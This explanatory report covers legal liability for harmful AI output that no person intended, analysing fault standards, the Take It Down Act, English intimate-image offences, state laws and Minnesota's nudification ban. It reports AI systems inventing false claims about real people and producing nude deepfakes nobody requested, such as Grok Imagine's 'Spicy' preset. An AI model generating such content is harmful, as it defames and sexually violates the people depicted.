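# Legal liability for harmful AI-generated content that no person intended

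## How harmful content arises without intent, and why the law asks about intent

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to an input, and some of that output harms people. A chatbot may produce text accusing a real person of a crime that never took place, or an image tool may return a nude picture of someone who never posed for one. The law has long had rules about false accusations, and many countries now have rules about making or sharing sexual images without consent. But many of these rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, and it may be that nobody intended the AI output or even knew of it. Since the early 2020s, courts and legislatures have been working out who, if anyone, is liable in such cases.

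This report refers to four parties. The provider is the company that develops a system or offers it to the public. The deployer puts someone else's system to work, as a shop does when it runs a customer chatbot. The user types the prompt or sets the task. The victim is the person whom the output depicts or describes, and has often never used the system. "Fault" is the legal term for the state of mind, or the lack of care, that a law requires before it holds a party responsible.

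### Why models produce things nobody asked for

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. The model learns from a large body of text which word is likely to come next, and it builds an answer one word at a time without looking facts up in a checked record. Many chatbots now fetch web pages that match the question and give them to the model. This helps, but the model still composes the answer and can attribute to a page something the page does not contain.

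Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular models, asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different plausible title, and none was right. The paper gives two causes. First, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every training document was accurate. Second, most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. The second cause matters more to a lawyer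 because it makes false statements a foreseeable result of how companies build and grade their models, and a court can ask companies about those practices.

Image generators fill gaps in a similar way. In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine showed a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, in a top that bared her midriff, though she had been wearing a dress. Thomson (2024) recounts in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress* that Nine had resized the picture to fit its screen layout and blamed an Adobe Photoshop tool that extends an image beyond its original borders without needing a text prompt. Thomson explains that if the original photograph reaches the hips, the tool continues the dress. If the crop stops at mid-torso, the software has to supply a body and clothes based on what usually appears in pictures of that kind, and the results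 vary much more.

### Three fact patterns

Who wanted what makes a large difference to the legal analysis, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

In pattern (a), nobody sought the harmful content. For example, a user asks a chatbot about a local solicitor, and the reply includes a false claim that the solicitor was convicted of fraud. Neither the user nor the provider wanted that claim or knew of it before it appeared.

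In pattern (b), the user asked for something harmless and the system added harmful content. Purcell's photograph is an example, if Nine's account is right. Another is a 2024 case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. A conference's social media manager used an AI tool to lengthen a square, cropped photo of a speaker, Elizabeth Laraki. The tool added a lower half in which Laraki's blouse was unbuttoned further, with a hint of underwear showing.

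In pattern (c), the user wanted the harm and the provider did not, or at least says it did not. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that users of the chatbot Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images in the winter of 2025–26. These images raise the question of what the provider intended.

Patterns (a) and (b) are the core cases of harm that no person intended. Pattern (c) has an obvious wrongdoer, the user, but it matters here because the victim may be unable to find that user and will try to hold the provider liable instead. A company that sells a nudification tool, which turns ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images, fits none of the three patterns because it intends its customers to make those images.

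The best-documented example of pattern (b) is a set of press tests from August 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just released Grok Imagine, an app feature that makes pictures from a text prompt and turns them into short videos using one of four presets, including "Spicy". In the original report, The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), reporter Jess Weatherbed asked for images of Taylor Swift celebrating at Coachella "with the boys" and got more than 30. She opened one that showed Swift in a skirt and halter top, chose "Spicy", and confirmed a birth year. In the resulting video, Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong. This was Weatherbed's first attempt, and she had not asked for nudity.

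The Verge also reported that the image generator returned blank squares when Weatherbed asked it for nudes outright, so xAI had blocked direct requests but left the preset able to undress people. The preset did not always do this, and in some clips Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes, but in several she was mostly undressed.

*From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) summarises similar results from two other outlets. Deadline asked for Scarlett Johansson walking the red carpet and got a clip in which she lifted her dress to show her underwear, though some attempts were blocked. Gizmodo found that prompts about women often produced topless or fully nude videos, while videos of men such as Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama showed them at most partly undressed, even when the wording was identical. These were informal tests by journalists, with no count of how often each result occurred, but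 they make it hard to dismiss the Swift video as a fluke.

It is unclear whether anyone intended Grok Imagine to produce nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Imagine Reportedly Produces Nonconsensual Taylor Swift Deepfake Nudes Without Explicit Prompting* (2025) has a machine-generated label that classifies the intent as "unintentional". Firstpost's *Grok’s at it again* quotes Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, as saying, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design." Both can be right, because the user's aim is separate from the provider's design. A user who picks "spicy" presumably expects something suggestive, so this is a less clear example of unintended content than a resized photograph. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that an xAI employee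 posted that the mode "can do nudity", and then that the tool would make photorealistic videos of people. The employee later deleted both posts. However, xAI's own acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses of people.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers sort states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted in 1962. The differences are easiest to see when the event stays the same, a car hitting a pedestrian, and only the driver's state of mind changes. The US Supreme Court made a similar comparison in Borden v. United States (2021), a sentencing case that FindLaw reprints, and the first three drivers below come from its opinions.

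A driver acts with purpose if he means to hit the pedestrian, as when he sees a neighbour he hates and steers at him. He acts with knowledge if he does not want the collision but is aware that it is practically certain, as when a getaway driver sees someone in the way and keeps going. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that knowledge counts regardless of the person's "affirmative desire". A driver who does 80 miles an hour through a residential street and hits a child is reckless if he neither wanted nor expected to hit anyone but knew it could happen. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

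Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. The driver who is fiddling with the radio and never notices the crossing is negligent because he should have noticed it. Strict liability, the lowest level, does not depend on the driver's state of mind at all. It can apply when he is sober, attentive and within the speed limit, and somebody still gets hurt. Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (1952) makes the keeper of the vehicle pay for the damage even then, except in cases of force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have averted. The driver, who may be a different person, is liable only if he is at fault. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this combination as the core of the German system. Two people can therefore face different standards of liability for the same collision, and so can the user and the provider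 of an AI system for the same output.

Some finer points in the *Model Penal Code* bear directly on AI output:

- Proof of a higher rung always satisfies a lower one. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the prosecution needs at least recklessness.
- A statute can set a different rung for each element of an offence. It might require purpose for sharing an image but only recklessness about whether the person in it consented.
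- Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.
- The "person" whose mind matters is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. Software is not on the list, so a prosecutor cannot supply the missing intent by pointing to the model.

In pattern (a), a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day can be practically certain that some answers will contain false statements about people, but it doesn't know which answers or which people. The law does not usually treat this kind of general certainty as knowledge in other activities. If it did so here, every large provider would be knowingly making false statements all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* points out, in its account of the economic view, that societies permit road traffic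 and large construction projects even though it is statistically certain that people will die, and ask instead whether the level of risk is acceptable. That is a question of recklessness or negligence. Pattern (b) can sit higher on the ladder. A provider that ships a setting for sexual content, knows that it can produce nudity and lets it run on pictures of real people is aware of a much more specific risk, so recklessness is the natural argument.

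### What the victim or the state is asking for

How much fault a court requires also depends on which remedy someone seeks. There are four main remedies. The last column gives only the usual requirement for each, because some statutes differ.

| Remedy | Who seeks it | What the defendant faces | Fault usually required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The state | A conviction, with prison or a fine | Recklessness or more |
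| Damages | The victim | Payment to the victim | Often negligence, sometimes none |
| Order to stop | Usually the victim | A duty to remove the content or end the conduct | Often none |
| Regulator's penalty | A public authority | A fine, often with instructions to change the system | Often just the breach of a duty |

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic American explanation of why punishment is different in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector, was deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he found rusting practice-bomb casings. He hauled away three tons of them in broad daylight and made $84. He said he thought the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider that, and Morissette was convicted of knowingly converting government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson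 wrote that the idea of crime as something a person chooses is neither local nor passing, and compared it to the child's "But I didn't mean to". Because punishment condemns a person, it makes little sense to punish someone who had no idea he was doing wrong.

The same opinion describes a large exception. From the mid-nineteenth century, legislatures created public welfare offences, such as selling adulterated milk, for which the forbidden act is enough to convict. The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for tolerating them: the injury is the same whatever the seller intended, the seller can usually prevent it with reasonable care, and the penalties are commonly small and do little harm to a reputation. It also quoted an English judge who said, in an 1846 case about adulterated tobacco, that officers would very seldom succeed if they had to prove knowledge every time. The U.S. Department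 of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* lists food and drug, traffic and liquor offences as typical, but states that no certain guide separates the crimes that need a guilty mind from those that do not. A legislature could put AI output in this class. But the offences people most want to apply to it, such as those against sexual images, carry prison terms and considerable disgrace, so the justification for the exception does not extend to them.

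Civil law, by contrast, has to decide whether the victim or the person who caused the harm should bear the loss, which remains even if the defendant meant well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He did his honest best to prevent it but made things worse, and the fire burned down his neighbour's cottages. He had to pay because the court judged him by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what he was capable of. Civil negligence is also easier to establish than criminal negligence, which under the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. A civil claimant need only show that the case is more probable than not. For some activities the duty is stricter still. A driver in the common-law countries has a duty not to injure carelessly, but someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not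 to injure "full stop", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

Some civil claims depend on the defendant's state of mind. Deceit requires intent, and American defamation law requires a level of fault that depends largely on who the victim is.

Purcell's photograph shows how different remedies can depend on different facts. If Nine's account is true, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone there meant to undress her. A claim for damages could depend on whether a careful newsroom would have compared the picture with the original before airing it. Thomson notes that Adobe says a human has to oversee the tool. A defamation claim could depend on whether the image caused serious harm. An order not to show the picture again would depend on neither the newsroom's care nor serious harm. Fault can also change over time. Once Purcell had complained, Nine had notice, meaning it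 had been told what was wrong with the image, and anyone there who broadcast it again would have done so knowingly.

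## Intimate-image offences and the knowledge they require

A prosecutor dealing with an AI-made nude of a real person will probably start with the offences that legislatures wrote for such images. These offences cover publishing, sharing or making the images, and nearly all of them require that the defendant meant to do so or knew what the image was. Someone who sets out to make a deepfake easily meets that requirement. When nobody asked for the image, the prosecution usually fails on that requirement, although the exact reason differs between statutes.

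### The Take It Down Act

The main federal offence in the United States comes from the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Its criminal provisions, which took effect immediately, create separate offences for authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. This excludes obvious cartoons. The definition does not depend on anyone's intent, so a nude image that AI generates by accident can be a digital forgery.

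Congress took the Act's narrow definition of "intimate" from an earlier civil statute. Broadly, the picture must show uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a female nipple, or sexual acts or fluids. Georgie Purcell's bare midriff and the hint of underwear in Elizabeth Laraki's picture would fall outside the Act even if someone had faked them on purpose.

For a forgery of an adult, the government must prove that:

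- the defendant used an online service to "knowingly publish" it;
- the person depicted did not consent to the publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause her harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years. Consent means an affirmative and voluntary authorisation, free from fraud or coercion, and agreeing to the making of an image is not consent to its publication. Because actual harm is enough for the last element, the government does not have to prove malice. Liability for unintended content therefore depends almost entirely on the words "knowingly publish".

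The offence concerning minors has no consent or public-concern element, but the defendant must have published the forgery with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify somebody's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years. Causing harm without such intent is not enough, so a company that knowingly allows a nude forgery to be published, but has none of these aims, may be guilty if the person depicted is 18 but not guilty under this provision if she is 17. Congress left images that count as child pornography to other statutes, which will often cover such cases but also require knowledge.

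Congress did not define "knowingly" or "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, suggests that a court might read "publish" in its ordinary sense, making something known to the public. Sending a picture to one person would then not count. At least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing activity, though under a different section of the same statute. If the word is ambiguous, courts should prefer the reading that favours the defendant, under the rule of lenity. On the narrow reading, a chatbot that shows a nude image only to the user who typed the prompt has not published it, so for a large share of unintended images, courts would not need to decide whether anyone acted knowingly.

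Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person sentenced under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026 after pleading guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had sent women threats along with real and AI-made sexual images, and had posted hundreds of images to an abuse site. The sentence covers all of these offences together, so it is little guide to the penalty for a forgery alone. Because Strahler's intent was clear, the case also doesn't show how courts will interpret "knowingly" when a defendant's intent is in doubt.

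### Sharing and creating in England and Wales

English law has separate offences for sharing an intimate image, creating one and asking for one. Under section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since 31 January 2024, a person commits an offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, someone in an intimate state, if the person depicted did not consent and the sharer did not reasonably believe they did. The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes. This basic offence carries up to six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if the sharer wants to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acts for somebody's sexual gratification.

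The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the creation offence, section 66E, which came into force on 6 February 2026. It applies to anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another adult without her consent and without a reasonable belief that she consents. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of the person but is not one, or not only one. The creator doesn't have to show the image to anybody or have a bad motive, but has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is again six months. A companion offence, section 66F, covers intentionally requesting such an image, even if nobody makes it, and agreeing to an offer counts as a request. A later provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it a crime to make or supply tools for creating these images.

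These offences apply different levels of fault to the act and to consent. The defendant must intend the act, but a careless mistake about consent is no defence. The court asks whether his belief in consent was reasonable and what steps he took to check. A man who digitally undresses a colleague in a photograph because he assumes she won't mind is therefore likely to be guilty. But the prosecution must first prove intention, and the most natural reading is that the defendant must intend to create an intimate image, not just any image, so carelessness about what a tool might produce is not enough.

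### How three states differ

American states had laws on intimate images long before Congress acted, and they disagree about how much fault to require. Three statutes show the range:

| State | The act | What else the defendant must know or want |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Intentionally disseminating a private sexual image | That he knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented |
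| Vermont | Knowingly disclosing a nude or sexual image without consent | An intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person depicted |
| New York | Intentionally disseminating or publishing an intimate image | An intent to harm the person's emotional, financial or physical welfare |

New York's statute expressly covers digitally created images. A man who posts a nude image of a woman, carelessly believing that she agreed, could be guilty in Illinois, but Vermont and New York also require that he meant to harm her. This difference matters less for an unintended AI image, because even Illinois requires that someone intentionally disseminate the picture. The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest courts of six states, including Illinois and Vermont, have upheld such laws against free-speech challenges.

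### How far "knowingly" reaches

In "knowingly publish a digital forgery", "knowingly" could apply only to publishing, or also to what the picture shows. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994). Rubin Gottesman's company had sold an undercover police officer 49 videotapes of Traci Lords, a pornographic actress who was under 18 when she made them. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" transported or distributed a visual depiction, if the depiction involved a minor in sexual conduct. Grammatically, "knowingly" applied only to the transport or distribution. The federal appeals court had held that the statute therefore did not require knowledge of the performer's age, and had struck it down for that reason.

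The Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading "knowingly" to cover both the sexual nature of the material and the age of the performers. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion gives examples of people who would have been criminals under the literal reading. A druggist who returns a roll of developed film without looking at it has knowingly distributed whatever is on it, and a courier who delivers a box marked "film" has knowingly transported its contents. The Court did not believe that Congress wanted to punish such people, especially as the maximum sentence was then ten years in prison. It presumed that a guilty state of mind must attach to each element that turns innocent conduct into a crime.

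Because "a digital forgery" directly follows "knowingly publish" in the Take It Down Act, a court would very likely require the defendant to know that the picture was an intimate one of a real person. Whether the defendant must also know that the person did not consent is less certain. Courts presume that a defendant must know the facts that make otherwise lawful conduct criminal, and that presumption should apply to lack of consent. But lack of consent appears in a separate list of conditions, next to one that harm alone can satisfy, and a prosecutor could argue that Congress meant all of the conditions to be objective. A provider that did not know the image existed could rely on the first requirement alone.

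The Supreme Court noted that a person who makes child pornography can be guilty without knowing the performer's age, because a producer meets the performer and can find out how old she is. This exception for producers fits AI companies poorly. The provider of an image generator produces pictures in a sense, but it meets no performer. The exception also leaves the government to prove that the producer knew he was making a sexual film. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have gone further and placed the risk of error about age on everyone who knowingly deals in hard-core pornography. His argument is not binding, but it would suit a company that markets a sexual mode much better than one whose ordinary photo editor unexpectedly produces a sexual image.

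AI-generated abuse images that depict no real child raise a separate difficulty. Cole describes an August 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing such images at home. The defendant still faces charges for production and distribution.

### The constitutional minimum

Congress or a state could try to avoid the problem with a statute that requires less fault, but the First Amendment limits how far they can lower the requirement. In the case that led to *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. To convict him, Colorado had to prove only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, not that he understood this himself. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment and held that, for a "true threat", the state must prove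 that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threatening violence.

The Constitution does not protect threats, but the Court in *Counterman* worried that people might withhold lawful speech for fear that a jury would consider it a threat. It had applied similar reasoning to false statements about public figures, for which liability also requires at least recklessness. *Counterman* does not settle the rule for intimate images, but its reasoning casts some doubt on laws such as Illinois's, under which a careless mistake about consent can lead to prison. A state could reply that a ban on publishing private nude images deters very little speech that anyone values.

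A footnote in the same opinion matters more for unintended AI output. The Court separated awareness of a message's contents from awareness that the contents are threatening, and allowed recklessness only for the second. Everyone in the case agreed that the state must prove the first. A person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it holds a threatening letter "cannot be liable for the communication". *X-Citement Video* cites an older decision, *Smith v. California* (1959), which held that a state may not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof of some guilty state of mind about its contents. A provider whose system sends out a nude that no human has seen is in much the same position as the person with the envelope. The comparison is weaker if the provider knew that its system sometimes produced such images, because the Court had no reason to consider a sender with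 that kind of knowledge.

### A nude that nobody requested

Suppose a user asks an image app for a picture of a named councillor opening a library. The system returns a photorealistic nude with the councillor's face. The app posts every picture to a public feed without the user's approval. One company, the provider, runs the model and the app, and a second company runs the social media platform that hosts the feed.

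The councillor did not consent, she has never posed nude in public, the nudity is of no public concern, and she is badly distressed. Four of the five elements of the Take It Down Act's adult offence are therefore present whoever the defendant is. The fifth is knowing publication, and the English offences pose a similar problem:

| | User | Provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it publish the image? | Doubtful: the app posted it | Probably, through the app | Arguably, by hosting the feed |
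| Did it know what the image showed? | Not before posting | Only if an employee saw it | Not before a report |
| Did it intend to create an intimate image? | No | No, on the usual facts | No: it created nothing |
| Did it intend to share one? | No | No, on the usual facts | No |

The user has the simplest defence. He asked for a woman in a library, so he neither knew of the nude nor intended it, and a charge under the English request offence fails for the same reason. If he sees the picture and reposts it, he publishes it knowingly. If he only leaves it up, a prosecutor would have to argue that failing to delete it counts as publishing it, and the rule of lenity weighs against that reading. The result could also change if he had picked a setting like Grok Imagine's "Spicy" for the councillor's photograph. Section 66F covers requests "in general or specific terms", so choosing a preset that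 he understands to produce nudity might count as a request.

The prosecution can probably prove that the provider published the image, since the company built an app that posts pictures by itself. The Take It Down Act carries over a 1996 defence for those who only provide access or connection to a network outside their control, but the defence excludes a service that includes "the creation of the content". The prosecution fails because it cannot prove the knowledge the offence requires. It also cannot treat the provider as the user's accomplice, because the user has committed no crime. The prosecution could succeed if a moderator saw the image in a queue and approved it.

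The case is harder if the provider's automatic filter labels the image as nude and the app posts it anyway. The company then has the relevant information, but only in a log that nobody has read. Since the law does not treat software as a person with a guilty mind, a court would probably look for an employee who set the filter's threshold and understood what would get past it.

The platform can deny knowledge until somebody reports the picture. The Congressional Research Service points out that Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content, does not bar federal prosecutions. The platform might try the access defence, which appears to depend on whether it owns or controls the site where the image appeared, but few courts have interpreted that defence. After a report, the platform knows what it is hosting, but it is uncertain whether keeping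 the image online counts as publishing it again. In most cases, the 48-hour removal duty addresses the problem more directly.

### When a company knows that it happens

The provider may know that its system sometimes undresses people. If the app handles a million harmless requests a day and returns a nude once in every 10,000, the provider can expect about a hundred such pictures a day. A prosecutor could argue that it therefore publishes them knowingly, even if it could not name the women in advance, just as a man who fires into a crowd doesn't need to know whom he will hit.

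This argument has some force, because not knowing the victim's identity is rarely a defence. But the gunman performs a single act that is practically certain to hurt someone, whereas the provider answers a million separate requests, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of producing a nude. The offence concerns publishing "a digital forgery" of a particular person, so the provider must presumably know that that particular publication is highly probable. Judging providers by the total number of nudes would also treat a popular service more harshly than a small competitor whose product produces them at a higher rate.

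The rate per use therefore matters more than the daily total. If a preset undresses women in half of all attempts, and the provider's own tests have shown this, each use carries a high probability of producing a nude, and the argument that the provider acted knowingly is quite strong. At rates between these extremes, the provider may well be reckless, but the Take It Down Act does not punish recklessness.

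English law reaches a similar result through its definition of intention. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not want if it was virtually certain to follow from his act and he realised this. A one-in-10,000 fault is far from virtually certain, and even the bad preset would not meet the test.

Prosecutors can also try to prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. The Congressional Research Service notes that "knowingly" usually requires actual awareness of the nature of the material, but that courts have sometimes accepted wilful blindness instead. The Supreme Court set out two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to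 avoid learning of it. A company does not meet either requirement merely by failing to inspect every picture. It would come much closer if it received many complaints about nudes and then cancelled its safety tests to avoid recording the results. The prosecution would still need to link that decision to the kind of pictures covered by the charges.

A court also has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under American federal law, a company is generally criminally liable for an employee who commits an offence within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, so one moderator's decision can be enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what several employees knew, so that a bank could not escape liability by dividing up its work. Other courts have been wary of doing this. If one engineer knew that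 the filter was off and another knew that the preset produced nudity, combining their knowledge would help a prosecutor show that the company knew both facts, but not that it knew about the councillor's picture. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the few people who direct the company, although recent legislation has extended liability to some senior managers' conduct.

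### What the victim can claim herself

The councillor could also sue, and a civil claim requires proof of somewhat less. Section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, lets a person sue whoever disclosed an intimate picture of her without her consent, if the discloser knew that she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and can ask the court to order the picture taken down. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) describes this law, which took effect in October 2022, as the first federal law aimed at spreading such images without authorisation.

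Section 6851 is more promising for the councillor than the criminal offence. "Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so showing the nude to one user might be enough, and recklessness about consent is sufficient. She could argue that a provider recklessly disregards consent if it lets anyone generate pictures of real people, knows that some come out nude, and never asks whether the people shown agreed. The provider would answer that nobody can disregard consent to a disclosure they do not know they are making. The text gives her argument some support, because the section does not separately require knowledge of what the picture shows.

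Her first obstacle, however, is that section 6851 may not cover AI images. The Congressional Research Service gives arguments on both sides. In the Take It Down Act, Congress listed "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" as separate offences and did not amend section 6851, which suggests that the civil claim covers only real pictures. But Congress also defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the term in section 6851 already included forgeries.

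The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would remove this doubt by adding a claim specifically for digital forgeries. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had stalled in the House of Representatives. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

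The bill would allow $150,000 in fixed damages, or $250,000 where the conduct is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and courts could add punitive damages. Labelling the picture as fake would not be a defence. A victim could sue over production alone if the producer knew, or recklessly disregarded, that she did not consent and was likely to be harmed. But she would have to show that the defendant "knowingly" produced, disclosed or solicited the forgery, or knowingly possessed it with intent to disclose it. The councillor would have a claim that plainly covers AI images, but she would have to prove that the provider knew about hers.

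## Laws that put duties on the makers of tools and on platforms

A legislature can impose duties on platforms and toolmakers that apply even when no one intended a particular harmful image. It can require platforms to remove an image once the victim's complaint has made them aware of it. It can also forbid companies to offer tools that produce such images, which makes a company liable for what its product does. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the second approach as a shift away from penalising the individuals who create or share deepfakes.

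Some of these laws still require a degree of fault:

| Law | Who must comply | State of mind needed | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms that host users' content | None, once a valid request arrives | Civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Anyone who owns or controls the tool | None | $500,000 per use, plus damages to the victim | In effect from 1 August 2026; temporarily blocked on 2 October |
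| California AB 621 | Makers and sharers of deepfake pornography, and those who help them | For helpers, knowledge or recklessness | $250,000 in fixed damages for malicious conduct | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal-content duties | Services where users share content, and search services | None for the basic duties | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, if higher | In force since March 2025 |
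| EU AI Act, 2026 prohibition | Providers and deployers | Depends on the system's purpose and safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, if higher | Due to apply from 2 December 2026 |

### Removal after a complaint

The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions require knowing publication, but its removal duty does not. Since 19 May 2026, every covered platform has had to run a process for removal requests. The victim, or someone acting for her, sends a signed written request with information that helps locate the image, a good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

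The councillor shown in a nude picture that nobody requested could use this process as soon as she learned of the picture. She would not have to show who made it or why. If the platform ignored her, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, could treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties. The Act does not let her sue the platform herself for missing the deadline.

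A stand-alone chatbot is probably not a covered platform. The definition covers websites, online services and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. A social network such as X qualifies. A chatbot that shows each answer to one user does not look much like a forum, and the provider's model generates the answer rather than the user. A victim could argue that the user supplied the prompt, and perhaps the photograph, so the picture is partly user-generated. That argument is stronger if the app also has a public gallery.

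The definition also covers services that publish or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. This may include a nudification site, but probably not an ordinary chatbot that occasionally produces a nude by accident. Leaving out such chatbots may matter less than it seems, because a victim is unlikely to learn of a picture that only one user has seen, and if the user posts it on a social network, that network has to remove it.

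The main objection to the removal duty is that platforms will take down lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, while a platform that wrongly leaves one up risks an FTC penalty. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest the removal. An adult performer could therefore lose a video she chose to publish because someone else claimed to be the woman in it. Supporters can answer that the definition of an intimate image is narrow, and that a platform can restore a picture but cannot undo two weeks of circulation. That answer is weaker when consent is disputed, because a moderator can rarely settle the dispute in 48 hours. But the objection is weak for unintended AI nudes, since hardly anyone has a legitimate interest in keeping them online.

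Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services to act before anyone complains. A service on which users share content must assess the risk that they will share illegal material, including intimate images, take proportionate steps against it, and swiftly remove any such material it becomes aware of. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok's images, but said the Act did not let it investigate the stand-alone Grok service, which creates such images. The following month, the government announced that it would bring more chatbots within the law.

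### What Minnesota banned

Minnesota's legislature decided not to wait for complaints. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service to let users "nudify" an image with it, or to nudify one for them. Nobody may advertise such a service either. To nudify an image is to alter or generate it so that it meets two conditions:

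- it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of an identifiable person did not show;
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The statute does not use "knowingly" or "intentionally", and it has no exception for consent. It exempts only services that require "technical skill", meaning that the user must apply substantial individual technological or artistic skill and judgment to control the output. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), written for the state's House of Representatives, explains that both the victim and the attorney general can take action against a company that breaks the ban. The victim can seek up to three times actual losses, punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

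If just one of the roughly one hundred unrequested nudes that the councillor's app might produce in a day broke the Minnesota law, the provider could owe up to $500,000 for that day alone. A court could impose less, but a general-purpose provider would still have good reason to switch off a feature it could not make almost perfectly reliable.

Lawmakers had been thinking mainly of users who intend harm. In February 2026 three women told a House committee that a man they knew had used the technology on them and on dozens of other women. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts this testimony. It also cites an estimate, given to another committee, that a social media site's new AI tool had made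 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the bill.

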